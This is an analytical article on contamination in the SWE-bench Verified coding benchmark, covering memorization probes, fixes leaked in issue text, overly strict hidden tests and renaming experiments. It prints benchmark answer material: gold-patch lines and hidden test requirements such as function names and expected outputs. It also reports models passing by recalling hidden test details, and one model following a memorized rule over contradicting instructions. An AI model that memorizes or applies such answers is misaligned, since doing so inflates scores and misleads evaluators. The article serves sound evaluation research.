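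#### Gemini and the trailing newline

The example for Gemini 3 Flash is much stronger. In the task django-11099, the pattern Django uses to validate usernames ended in `$`, which in Python also accepts a line break at the end of the name. The fix replaces `$` in two places with `\Z`, which does not accept one.

According to OpenAI, Gemini was given only the task's ID. It described the right bug, named the right file and gave both changed lines with the correct line numbers. The number in the ID, 11099, identifies a pull request and doesn't indicate that the bug involves usernames, so Gemini must have learned the connection between the number and the bug in training.

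Even so, when GPT-5 prompted Gemini for the exact text of the issue, Gemini did not reproduce it exactly. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse had proposed a pattern that starts with `\A` and ends with `\Z`. A later comment on the issue explains that the original `^` behaved the same way as `\A`, so the final fix kept `^`. Gemini's version of the issue gives the final pattern as the proposed fix, instead of Grosse's. Gemini seems to have memorized what the bug was and what the final code looked like, and filled in the rest.

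The corrected pattern is still in Django's published source code, so a model that knows which bug the number refers to can easily recall the fix from general familiarity with Django.

#### Claude and the deleted comment

For astropy-13236, a task from the astronomy library Astropy, GPT-5 told Claude Opus 4.5 what the issue was about and asked it to quote a comment and the code beneath it. Claude quoted both word for word, six lines in all, and named the right file and function. A model would be very unlikely to produce this by reasoning.

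But the gold patch deletes those six lines. Claude had memorized code that was in Astropy before the fix, which any agent taking the test can read in the repository. This is better evidence that Claude knew the old file very well than that it recalled the pull request's change, which is how OpenAI presents it. Knowing which lines to delete would be an advantage, but GPT-5 had already written in its question that the fix stopped an automatic conversion, and the quoted code performs that conversion.

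#### What the examples leave open

OpenAI concludes that each of the three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions, which is well supported for Gemini and plausible for the others. It does not report how many of the 500 tasks produced strong contamination for any of the models, and the examples can't show whether contamination affects five tasks or 300.

The method also tends to find as much recall as possible. GPT-5 had the answer, 15 turns to elicit it, and the ability to adjust its questions along the way. With that much steering, some matches will come from hints and good guesses, particularly for one-line fixes. The second judge should have removed the worst cases, but the GPT-5.2 example passed every check, including a human review, and OpenAI wrongly called it exact. Hints are unlikely to explain all the matches, though, because the same procedure found fewer and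 milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro.

### Revealing the issue piece by piece

Unlike OpenAI, Chen and colleagues report how often they found recall. They tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite by revealing each issue in stages, and found recall in more than 65% of tasks for each model.

The experts sorted the answers into four categories:

- no valid recall
- recall of the files or names that the fix affects
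- recall of the logic of the repair
- recall of actual patch content, changed lines or details of the tests

Only the last category is close to memorization of a fix. It covers more than 18% of tasks for every model, or at least 90 of the 500, which is a lot if the experts judged correctly. Recall of the repair logic is much harder to interpret, because a capable model should be able to work out that logic from a description of the bug.

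The staged hints make this problem worse as the test goes on. After a few rounds, the prompt may contain enough of the issue for a model to deduce the rest. A model told that Django's check accepts usernames with a trailing line break could suggest `\Z`, which is in the actual patch, without having seen the fix. The experts could also decide after each round whether to stop or ask for something more specific, so, as with GPT-5, the questioner knew what a successful answer looked like.

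Chen and colleagues could have measured how much of this is deduction by repeating the test on the 110 issues, all newer than GPT-5.4-mini, that they use elsewhere.

Their other results suggest that much of the recall is of little use. GPT-5.1 resolved 44.6% of Verified tasks as an agent in a simple scaffold, and GPT-5.4-mini resolved 46.8%. Both showed clear recall on more than 65% of tasks, so each must have recalled something about at least 18% of all tasks and still failed them. Either what they recalled was too vague to help, or they did not use it.

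### Solving the same task five times

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, tried to detect memorization without a questioner. Song assumed that a model reciting a memorized fix will give the same answer every time, while a model that is reasoning will vary. Claude Opus 4.6 solved each of nine Verified tasks in five separate sessions, for 45 runs in total. Each session was a new conversation with the same issue text. Song set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero, but small differences in how the hardware processes each request still produce some variation.

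Three of the tasks were the ones in OpenAI's published examples. Song chose three others because their tests had known faults, and three as controls because nobody had reported contamination in them and most systems failed them. In the table, a variation of zero means all five answers were identical, and a match of one means all five matched the gold patch exactly.

| Task | Chosen as | Variation | Match with gold patch | Average length (tokens) |
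|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-11451 | Suspect | 0.000 | 1.000 | 154 |
| django-11099 | Suspect | 0.000 | 0.911 | 256 |
| astropy-13236 | Suspect | 0.451 | 0.297 | 1,156 |
| astropy-7606 | Faulty tests | 0.002 | 0.283 | 473 |
| matplotlib-20488 | Faulty tests | 0.557 | 0.093 | 1,246 |
| django-10097 | Faulty tests | 0.699 | 0.354 | 1,320 |
| scikit-learn-14894 | Control | 0.592 | 0.211 | 1,164 |
| pytest-7571 | Control | 0.581 | 0.414 | 1,084 |
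| xarray-3151 | Control | 0.714 | 0.394 | 1,424 |

Claude gave the same answer all five times on each of the two Django tasks suspected of contamination, and it began each answer with the patch, without any analysis. In separate runs that checked its patches, it passed the tests in all ten runs on these two tasks and in none of the 35 runs on the other seven. Song combines the variation among answers and their match with the gold patch into a contamination score, and reports that the score perfectly separates contaminated tasks from genuine reasoning.

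The perfect separation in scores between contaminated tasks and the others is circular, because Song counts a task as contaminated if its score is at least 0.6. With the original labels, the separation fails. The suspect astropy-13236 scores 0.509, below the controls pytest-7571 (0.529) and astropy-7606 (0.641).

Even without memorization, the answers could be identical because the two Django fixes are very short and leave little room for variation. The controls were hard tasks with answers more than four times as long. A fairer control would use equally short fixes that are too new for Claude to have seen.

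Claude did not need to have memorized the gold patch for django-11451, because it could have copied the fix from the issue text, which all of Song's sessions included. In that issue, *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, Augustin quoted the function, marked where the problem arises, and suggested the line that the gold patch adds. GPT-5.2 had seen only part of the issue's title when it put the same line in the wrong place.

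The same is largely true of django-11099, where Grosse's report gives a replacement pattern and calls the change trivial. Claude's five identical answers closely but not perfectly matched the gold patch. Using Grosse's pattern would explain this, since it differs from the final one only at the start, but other small differences would give a similar result.

### Recall on request and recall in a normal run

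The Astropy task in both OpenAI's and Song's work offers a rare comparison between what a model can recite and what it does on the task. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted the six lines that the gold patch deletes. Claude Opus 4.6, given only the issue, wrote five different patches, and all five failed the tests. Song concludes that the task was contaminated for Opus 4.5 and clean for Opus 4.6.

Claude Opus 4.6 might also have been able to quote the lines, but Song never asked it to, and nobody has published five separate attempts by Claude Opus 4.5. Either way, Opus 4.5 could quote the code when asked, yet the next model in the series, Opus 4.6, did not produce a correct fix.

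Models sometimes use what they remember without being prompted to. GPT-5.2 was working on a task normally when it recalled from Django's release notes an option that the hidden tests required, and the memory helped it pass. One case is little evidence of how often this happens. To estimate how much recall inflates scores, researchers would need to know how many tasks a model resolves only because it remembers the fix, and none of these four projects measured that. Models probably don't need to remember the fix to resolve the two Django tasks that feature most prominently in these projects, because the issue text already contains one.

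## Answers supplied with the task

It is not unusual for an issue to contain its own fix, as the two Django issues do. This kind of solution leakage can help a model even with a task that wasn't in its training data. Using newer tasks doesn't remove it, because people who report bugs still suggest fixes.

*Agentless* (2024), the paper behind the scaffold of that name, sorted the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite by how much of the solution they contain. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic count of issues containing solutions in the full benchmark, looking only at tasks that a model had resolved. Aleithan (2025) revised those figures in a master's thesis with the same title.

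### From a hint to a finished patch

The path to the right file appears in 27% of Verified issues. It saves the model a search but does not explain the bug. Many reporters give more than a path. Aleithan quotes a Django issue about password-reset links that still work after a user has changed their email address. The reporter writes that the fix is to add the address to `_make_hash_value()`. This gives the model the method to change and the value to add. The model still has to write the code and handle users who have no email address, which the reporter notes that Django allows.

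Another reporter named the type of error the code should raise. The task flask-5014 comes from Flask, a framework for building websites, in which a Blueprint is a named part of a site. The issue is two sentences long. The reporter explains that things go wrong when a Blueprint has an empty name, and suggests that Flask raise a `ValueError`, Python's standard error for an unacceptable value. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, print the issue beside the gold patch, which adds two lines:

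```
if not name:
    raise ValueError("'name' may not be empty.")
```

The issue supplies both the condition and the type of error. The model only has to find the code that creates a Blueprint and write a message. Both are easy because the code is in a file called blueprints.py and already contains a similar check, which raises a `ValueError` if the name includes a dot. The gold patch goes directly above that check. Without the suggested error type, a model could have copied it from the existing check, so that hint may have helped very little.

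Some reporters supply code for the fix. In another Django issue that Aleithan quotes, Django wrongly drops a sorting instruction from a database query when the instruction spans several lines. The reporter names the method at fault, quotes the faulty line and offers two lines of replacement code as a quick fix. In SymPy issue 16669, the reporter pastes the exact code needed to resolve the issue.

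An issue can also suggest the wrong fix. *Agentless* classifies 5.0% of the Lite issues as misleading because the reporter proposes a solution that differs from the one the developers adopted. A model that follows such a suggestion may do worse than one that doesn't.

### Counting leaks among resolved tasks

Aleithan and colleagues examined patches that GPT-4 wrote in a scaffold called SWE-agent, which was then the best open-source system on the full set. Its resolve rate was 12.47%, or 286 tasks, but the test logs confirmed a complete pass for only 251 of them. Three developers compared each of the 251 patches with the gold patch, read the issue and its comments, and settled disagreements by discussion.

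"SWE-Bench+" reports that 32.67% of the 251 patches that passed had a leaked solution. Another 31.08% were wrong, incomplete or in an unrelated part of the code, and passed because the tests were too weak to catch it. With both groups removed, the paper puts the resolve rate at 3.97%.

The table compares the 2024 paper with the 2025 thesis. All figures are for SWE-agent with GPT-4, and the percentages are shares of the resolved tasks examined. The paper's weak-test figures for Lite and Verified come from subtracting the leaks from its total of suspicious patches.

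| Version | Task set | Resolved tasks examined | Leaked solution | Weak tests | Resolve rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Full | 251 | 82 (32.7%) | 78 (31.1%) | 12.47% / 3.97% |
| Thesis | Full | 251 | 84 (33.5%) | 62 (24.7%) | 12.47% / 4.58% |
| Paper | Lite | 54 | 18 (33.3%) | 8 (14.8%) | 18.0% / 9.33% |
| Thesis | Lite | 54 | 21 (38.9%) | 9 (16.7%) | 18.0% / 8.00% |
| Paper | Verified | 112 | 37 (33.0%) | 25 (22.3%) | 22.4% / 10.0% |
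| Thesis | Verified | 112 | 43 (38.4%) | 19 (17.0%) | 22.4% / 10.0% |

The fall from 12.47% to 3.97% exaggerates the effect of leaks and weak tests, because the first rate is based on all 286 tasks and the second on only the 251 left after the log check. On those 251 tasks, the rate falls from 10.9% to 4.0%, with leaks accounting for 3.6 points and weak tests for 3.4. Elsewhere, the paper gives the final rate as 5.49%, which doesn't match these counts.

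The calculation also counts every task with a leak as a failure, which assumes the model could not have fixed any of those bugs without help. A fairer method would drop the leaked tasks and recalculate the rate on the rest. That requires counting leaks among the tasks the model failed as well as those it resolved.

The thesis finds 57 direct solutions and 27 hints among the leaks on the full set, and 30 direct solutions and 13 hints on Verified. OpenAI's screening of Verified therefore did not remove the problem. Brand and Denain point out that the selection favours clearly written issues with an unambiguous solution, so by discarding unclear issues, the screening may have favoured those that contain solutions or hints.

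### Comments that the model does not see

Aleithan and colleagues looked for solutions in both the issue and its comments because they believed that models receive both. In the standard setup, models don't receive the comments. Epoch AI gives the model the issue description, the repository, a token budget and a list of tools. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a Lite prompt that includes the issue description but omits the field containing the comments.

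A solution that appears only in the comments can't help a model that never reads them. The one-third figure is therefore too high as a measure of leakage in ordinary runs, by an amount that depends on how many leaks were only in comments. The SymPy example is not affected, because the code is in the issue description.

*Agentless* avoids this problem by classifying only the descriptions, and it covers all 300 Lite issues, whether or not a model resolved them. It found the exact gold patch in 4.3% of the descriptions and a complete set of steps toward the solution in another 9.7%, for a total of 14%, or 42 issues.

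These 42 issues allow a rough estimate of how much more often a model resolves tasks with leaked solutions. Aleithan and colleagues found direct solutions in 18 of the 54 Lite tasks that SWE-agent resolved. If all 18 were among the 42, SWE-agent resolved 43% of the tasks with a complete solution and 14% of the others. But the two projects used different definitions, and some of the 18 solutions may have been in comments, so the real gap is probably smaller.

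### How much the leaked text helps

If the person reporting a bug already knows the fix, the bug is probably simple. Models may therefore do better on tasks that include a suggested fix even if they ignore it. To test this, Aleithan took 94 issues that GPT-4o had resolved using the AutoCodeRover scaffold, found some form of leak in 64, and deleted the leaked text by hand. On a second attempt, the system still resolved 39 of the 64, failed 23, and produced invalid patches for two.

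At most, then, the leaked text was decisive for 25 of the 94 successes, or 27%. For a system with a resolve rate of 30%, that would be eight percentage points. The true share is probably lower. A model doesn't resolve the same tasks on every attempt, so the system would probably have failed a few of these 94 on a second attempt even with the issues unedited. Aleithan does not report running that test. The edits also removed some descriptions of how the software should behave, without which even a good programmer might build the wrong thing.

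Aleithan also reports results by type of leak. The system resolved 11 of 16 issues after a direct solution was removed, 25 of 45 after a hint was removed, and one of three after both were removed. These add up to 37, two short of the stated total. The system fixed most of the bugs whose direct solution had been removed, which suggests that it didn't much need those solutions. Aleithan instead takes the high success rate as a sign that direct solutions were the most useful to the model.

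In a newer comparison, Wu and colleagues looked at the ten best submissions on the Verified leaderboard as of October 2025. They selected tasks that all ten had resolved and tasks that all ten had failed, excluding any whose fixes they had detected in the models' training data. The issue contained solution hints in 21 of the 61 resolved tasks and in none of the 25 failed tasks.

That difference is too large to be chance, and memory of the fixes is a less likely explanation than usual. But the groups differ in other ways. Of the 61 resolved tasks, 49 needed changes to only one file, while 15 of the 25 failed tasks needed changes to several. More than half of the resolved issues also described a specific case that triggers the bug. Forty of the resolved tasks had no hint, and all ten systems still fixed them. The comparison also leaves out every task that some systems resolved and others failed,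 where a hint could matter most.

### Whether a hint is a flaw

Aleithan argues that copying a solution from the issue does not show that a model can solve problems. This objection is fair when the issue contains the whole fix, because finding the cause of a bug is a large part of the work. A score that includes such tasks overstates how well a model can diagnose bugs.

This objection is much weaker for hints. Part of a maintainer's job is to read users' suggestions and decide which to adopt, and a model that checks a suggestion and turns it into working code does the same job. In flask-5014, the `ValueError` is also part of the request. If the reporter had not specified it, a model could reasonably have raised a different error or replaced the empty name with a default.

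The boundary is especially unclear in the tool that Aleithan built to find leaks automatically, which uses GPT-4 to classify each issue. The prompt's example of a direct leak is a request for three new Django settings, with their names and default values. Those names specify what the developers should build, and a model that had to guess them would fail any tests that use them if it guessed wrong.

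Under a definition this broad, most issues contain a leak. The tool agreed with human reviewers on 86% of the Lite issues, and the final SWE-Bench+ set has only 707 tasks. If all 707 came from the full SWE-bench set, the tool rejected 69% of that set. A similar share of AutoCodeRover's successes, 64 of 94, had leaks, which is about twice the share in Aleithan's manual count for SWE-agent.

Removing all such text would leave more issues without the information needed to pass the tests, such as the name of a new function or the wording of an error message. *Agentless* found that 10% of Lite issues already lack this information. It would make more sense to remove only the issues that contain a complete patch and keep those in which the reporter describes the result they want.

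Hints limit how well a high score predicts performance on other work. Brand and Denain note that most engineers don't receive such clear requests in their daily work. A model that does well on Verified may do worse when the person reporting a problem doesn't know what caused it.

### The same text every year

The text of each issue stays the same from year to year, so leakage can affect the trend only if models change in how much they benefit from it. The inflation it causes is:

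inflation = share of tasks with a leak × (resolve rate on those tasks with the leaked text − resolve rate on them without it)

Suppose a quarter of the tasks contain a leak, and a model resolves 60% of them with the leaked text and 40% without it. Leakage then adds five percentage points to its score. A very weak model gains less because it often can't turn even a correct suggestion into a working patch. A very strong model also gains less because it can resolve most tasks without the leaked text, and the same is true of memorized fixes. As models improve, inflation from leakage therefore rises and then falls.

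The early scores fit the rising part of this pattern. Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the full set in 2023, so leakage can't have added more than two points. In Aleithan's revised count, 84 of the tasks that SWE-agent with GPT-4 resolved had leaks, which is 3.7 points of its 10.9% score. Leakage could explain at most 3.7 points of the nine-point rise between the two systems. If SWE-agent needed the leaked text as often as AutoCodeRover did, leakage would explain about 1.4 points.

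By 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97% on Verified, failing only 15 of the 500 tasks. Suppose a third of the issues contain a hint, and all 15 failures were among the other 333. The model would still have resolved more than 95% of those 333. If removing the hints lowered its success rate on the hinted tasks to the same level, its overall score would fall by about 1.5 points.

SWE-agent with GPT-4 scored 22.4% on Verified in 2024. The 43 tasks with leaks account for 8.6 points of that score, but the leaks would have added only about 3.4 points if SWE-agent depended on the leaked text as much as AutoCodeRover did. Leakage therefore explains almost none of the rise of about 75 points to Claude Opus 5, and may have made the rise look slightly smaller by raising the 2024 score. This estimate does not cover memorization, since a model could have memorized the fixes for tasks with no hint.

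*Agentless* partially checks this by rescoring published systems on the 249 Lite tasks left after removing issues with an exact patch, a misleading suggestion or too little information. Scores rose for every system that had been above 27% and fell for every system that had been below 20%. The best system rose from 43.0% to 45.8% and Claude 2 fell from 3.0% to 2.4%, widening the gap between them by about three points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leakage, because the filter removed near-impossible tasks as well as easy ones and kept issues that describe a complete solution in words. But it gives no sign that pasted answers had exaggerated the difference between weak and strong systems.

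Access to later fixes, through the repository's history or the web, helps an agent far more than a hint does. Its effect on the trend could also be less predictable, because access depends on how each evaluator sets up the test. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* describes disabling web access and solution lookup for every agent it compared. Scores from setups with such limits are not directly comparable with scores from setups without them.

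## Tests that reward knowing the original fix

A hint in the issue text helps every model, but memory matters more when the issue omits a detail that the hidden tests require. A correct repair then fails the tests unless the model guesses that detail, works it out from the repository or remembers it from the original fix.

### Two names the tests require

The task pylint-4551 comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors and includes a tool for drawing diagrams of a program's classes. A user complains that the diagrams leave out type hints, which state what kind of value a variable should hold. For a variable `a` with the hint `str`, the user wants to see something like `a : String`.

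There are several ways to add this. The project's developers wrote a new function named `get_annotation`, a name that, as OpenAI points out, appears nowhere in the issue. But the test file imports it:

```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

If the function doesn't exist, Python stops at this line and runs none of the tests in the file, so a model's code could draw correct diagrams and still fail the task. A model that has learned Pylint's later code may use the right name without being any better at fixing bugs. A model could also guess the name, since "annotation" is Python's own term for a type hint and `get_visibility` follows the same pattern.

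GPT-5.2 recalled the `edit_only` option from Django's release notes, and the tests for django-14725 require it. The task concerns model formsets, which let a website's users edit several database records on one page. The person who reported the issue wants a way to stop users from adding new records. GPT-5.2 named the option in its reasoning, worked out that its copy of the code might predate it, decided to add it and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

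This is clear evidence of recall, because GPT-5.2 described a later version of Django than the one it was working on. But it may not have needed to remember the fix, since the issue describes the goal as an "edit only" view and a model could have got the name from that. A model could also have chosen `can_add`, to match Django's existing `can_delete` and `can_order`, and it would then have failed the tests.

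### OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks

OpenAI looked for such faults in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, which covered the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they flagged. OpenAI found material faults in 59.4% of these 138 tasks. The counts below are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

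| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check behaviour that the issue does not describe | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

OpenAI gives the Pylint task as an example of narrow tests and sympy-18199 as an example of wide tests. The SymPy task concerns a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p. The original pull request fixed three issues with the function, and the tests cover all three. The model is told about only one of them, that the function misses zero as a solution. OpenAI found that models often fixed this issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

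OpenAI says in its summary that all 59.4% have tests that reject correct solutions. The breakdown supports this for the 75 tasks (54.3%) with narrow or wide tests, but OpenAI does not explain the other seven. Ganhotra also notes that OpenAI never published its labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't check its decisions or see how a given model does on the faulty tasks.

### A ceiling near 83.6%

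The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a figure that also appears in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, an uncontaminated model that solved everything else would score 83.6% (418 of 500 tasks).

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. Remembering hidden details of these tasks could have added at most 6.2 percentage points to GPT-5.2's score. OpenAI treats the 31 successes as a sign of contamination, but it published the model's reasoning only for the `edit_only` case.

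The best score OpenAI cited in February 2026 was 80.9%, which was below the ceiling. By September, 17 of the 88 results on Vals AI's leaderboard were above the ceiling, from 16 models by eight developers. The last column shows the fewest faulty tasks each model must have passed, assuming it solved all 418 other tasks.

| Model | Resolve rate | Tasks resolved | Faulty tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
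| GPT-5.2 | 75.8% | 379 | 0 |
| GPT 5.5 | 82.6% | 413 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 443 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 481 | 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | 482 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 485 | 67 |

Claude Opus 5 passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks. Either most of them could be solved without knowledge of the original fix, or the newest models have memorized much of what the hidden tests require.

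### Whether the tasks were really impossible

OpenAI calls the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", which is weaker than saying they set a fixed ceiling on scores. Its selection rule also allowed tasks that o3 had solved in some of its 64 runs, so passing a few of them is weak evidence of memorization. OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts GPT-5.2 had at the 31 tasks. A model that guesses a required name correctly one time in ten has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

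OpenAI picked tasks that o3 struggled with, so another model of equal ability but with different weaknesses would probably do better on them than o3 did. To show that memory of hidden details contributed to the improvement between models, OpenAI would need to report how many of the 82 tasks older and newer models each passed under the same conditions.

But the ceiling could also be too high. If o3 had remembered a hidden detail well enough to pass a task every time, the audit would have left that task out. Some of the 362 tasks that the engineers did not review may also have tests that require unstated details.

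The newest models could also have learned these details from OpenAI's February 2026 article, which printed both `get_annotation` and `edit_only`. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, so that model's training data could include OpenAI's explanation of what the tests require. This could account for only a handful of tasks, since OpenAI discussed so few by name.

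Tests on another benchmark suggest that recall of hidden requirements can increase sharply from one model to the next. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined two versions of the Chinese model Kimi on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. While solving tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated possible hidden test rules on nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3. On one task, K3.1 Pro listed the permitted pitch range for each of four singing voices, although the instructions didn't give any ranges.

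Choirs have conventional ranges, so a model could have supplied those numbers from knowledge of music. An automated judge also decided what counted as a hidden rule. But the same paper cites an experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker whose result is harder to explain by guessing. When they edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules, Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule. A model that was only guessing what its instructions left out should have followed the new text.

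### Strict tests across all 500 tasks

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked every task in SWE-bench Verified, including those o3 had solved easily. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task's issue and tests and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only when both models answered no.

In a trial on tasks labelled using earlier evidence, the method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those without. The trial used clear cases, so the method's accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown. The two models also weren't given the repository, where existing code sometimes specifies a detail that the issue leaves out.

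Aggarwal and Hu flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%. This is more than OpenAI's 82, partly because Aggarwal and Hu covered the whole set and partly because they flagged a task if even one reasonable fix would fail. One example is django-16667, in which a date field crashes when someone enters an extremely large year. The issue doesn't specify what the field should return instead, but the tests require exactly the text "0-0-0". They therefore reject a fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates.

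The 30 best submissions on the public leaderboard, dated from May 2025 to February 2026, resolved on average 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. They resolved about 36 flagged tasks each, so recalling hidden details could have added at most seven points to their average score. The actual gain is probably smaller, because many of the details are easy to guess. Nearly all of the top submissions passed the tests Aggarwal and Hu mention that require a particular error message or list order.

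One task shows how little some of these submissions used what was publicly known. In pylint-4661, a user asks Pylint to store its data under `~/.local/share`, but the tests require the system's cache folder. All 30 submissions failed, though any model that remembered where later versions of Pylint store their data could have passed.

The newest models do far better on flagged tasks than older ones. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in all, so it passed at least 102 of the 117 that Aggarwal and Hu flagged. It resolved 113 more tasks than the 30 older submissions did on average, and at least 66 of those 113 were flagged. More than half of the improvement therefore came from tasks where a reasonable fix could fail because it lacked a detail that the task didn't state.

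The difference is greatest on the 45 tasks that reviewers expected to take more than an hour. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 26 of these, and the older submissions resolved an average of 16% of them. On Vals AI's leaderboard, DeepSeek V4 Pro resolved all 45 and GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 44.

Skill must explain part of this, since the older submissions also failed about a third of the long tasks that were not flagged. A better model can also infer more from a project's conventions, but it would have to infer the required detail almost every time, even when several choices are equally reasonable. Memory is a more natural explanation for at least some of these successes, as is finding the later code during the test, if the setup allows it.

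To separate these explanations, Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models to reproduce the hidden details from the issue, with and without the repository, and comparing the results by model release date. A model that can supply a detail only when it has the repository is probably inferring it. If it can do so without the repository, it is more likely to be remembering the detail, although it could still be guessing.

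### The credit that correct fixes lose

Strict tests also lower scores by failing models that have fixed the reported problem. To estimate how often this happens, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests on flagged tasks. The loosened tests still had to fail on the unfixed code and pass with the gold patch. Aggarwal and Hu then rescored 2,186 patches from the top 30 submissions. These patches had originally failed the fail-to-pass tests but no regression tests.

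With the loosened tests, 61% of the patches passed. That would add between 33 and 60 tasks to each submission's total and raise the average resolve rate from 74.4% to 83.3%.

These gains are an upper limit, since a loosened test may accept a wrong fix. The new test for pylint-4661 would accept almost any folder with "pylint" in its path. When Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Many of the ones they inspected had missed a related case. The difference between 61% and 29% still suggests that the original tests rejected many correct fixes.

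For the older submissions, remembered details could have added at most 36 tasks to the average total, and strict tests could have removed at most 44. An average score near 74% could therefore be about right, or even too low.

Weak tests like those that Aleithan and colleagues found raise scores even without memorization. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a patch that passed its tests but broke a related feature that the tests didn't check. Aggarwal and Hu cite another project, SWE-ABS, whose stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions.

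Models lose fewer points to strict tests as they learn to satisfy them, which can exaggerate improvement over time. Strict tests lowered Claude Opus 5's score by at most three points, but may have lowered the older submissions' scores by as many as nine. Claude Opus 5 scores 22.6 points above the older submissions' average on the original tests. On the loosened tests, the gap would be between 13.7 and 16.7 points. Strict tests could therefore have exaggerated the improvement by as much as nine points, even if Claude Opus 5 correctly fixed every task it passed. The exaggeration is probably smaller, because some of the rescored patches were probably wrong and the submissions used different scaffolds.

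## Scores after familiar names and layouts are changed

Researchers can also test for memorization by changing the names and layout that a model might recognize in a repository, keeping the bug and the tests the same, and running the agent again. If the agent had relied on recognizing the code, its resolve rate should fall. The drop is an estimate of how much recognition raised the original score, as long as the changes don't also make the task harder.

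Chen and colleagues, who also ran the staged-hint recall test, built a tool called SchrodingerRepo to do this with SWE-bench Verified.

### What SchrodingerRepo changes

SchrodingerRepo makes four kinds of change, one of which is rewording the issue. A language model paraphrases and reorders the text and drops details the task doesn't need. A second model checks that no requirement is missing, and an engineer reviews the result.

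The tool renames the code by splitting the project's own names into words and swapping each word for another. Django's class QuerySet, which represents a database query, becomes LedgerSuite, and "Query" can become "Ledger" in other names too. Folders and files also get new names, but Python's built-in names and those of outside libraries stay the same. A translator converts what the agent reads, including the issue, into the new names and converts the agent's commands back before they run, so the renaming doesn't alter the files on disk.

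The tool also reorders functions, classes and methods within a file where the order doesn't affect how the code runs. Finally, a language model rewrites code so that it looks different but behaves the same way, including the bug. To save computing time, Chen and colleagues reordered only the files that the gold patch edits and rewrote only the code around the fix.

The researchers ran the project's tests on the reordered and rewritten code and kept a version only if the regression tests still passed and the fail-to-pass tests still failed, showing that the bug remained. For each kind of change, reviewers also compared 100 random tasks with the originals.

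Chen and colleagues checked the renaming less thoroughly. They restricted what the translator could alter and relied on the reviewers, but they don't report running the gold patches through the translator to see whether they still passed. A translation error could make a correct fix fail, and the resulting drop in score would look like an effect of the unfamiliar names.

### Renaming caused most of the drop

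The table shows resolve rates, in percent, on all 500 tasks. Every model worked in the same simple scaffold, mini-swe-agent.

| Change | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 44.6 | 72.8 |
| Reworded issue | 46.8 | 44.6 | 70.8 |
| New names | 40.4 | 37.2 | 66.8 |
| Reordered definitions | 43.4 | 43.0 | 72.0 |
| Rewritten code near the bug | 44.6 | 43.4 | 70.0 |
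| All four | 35.6 | 36.2 | 66.8 |

With all four changes, GPT-5.4-mini resolved 56 fewer tasks, GPT-5.1 resolved 42 fewer and DeepSeek 30 fewer. New names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, which accounts for all of DeepSeek's drop and most of GPT-5.1's. Reordering and rewriting also lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by a few points.

Rewording the issues barely changed the models' scores. If models recognized tasks mainly by the wording of the issue, their scores should have dropped. But a model could still recognize a bug from a paraphrase, and the reworded issues probably still included many of the fixes that reporters had suggested.

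Chen and colleagues tested Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of recall. Its score fell the furthest, from 56.7% to 42.3%. Without results for the other 200 tasks, we can't tell whether Gemini lost less on them, which would be good evidence of memorization.

The smaller differences in the table may be noise. Chen and colleagues write that they averaged three runs, each with the names and layouts changed in a different way. Yet every score in the table corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 500, which would be very unlikely if they were all averages of three runs. If the scores come from single runs, a difference of two or three points means little.

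The results are also weak evidence about the newest models, because no model tested on the full set scored above 73%. GPT-5.1's score of 44.6% is particularly low. *RepoMirage* reports 65.0% for the older GPT-5 in the same scaffold, so GPT-5.1 may have run with settings that allowed it little reasoning.

### More searching for the same fix

Changing the names and layouts also made the agents take more actions per task. GPT-5.1 took 62% more, GPT-5.4-mini 76% more, Gemini 81% more and DeepSeek 116% more. For GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek, more than 80% of the extra actions went into finding and understanding code, and the rest into editing and testing it.

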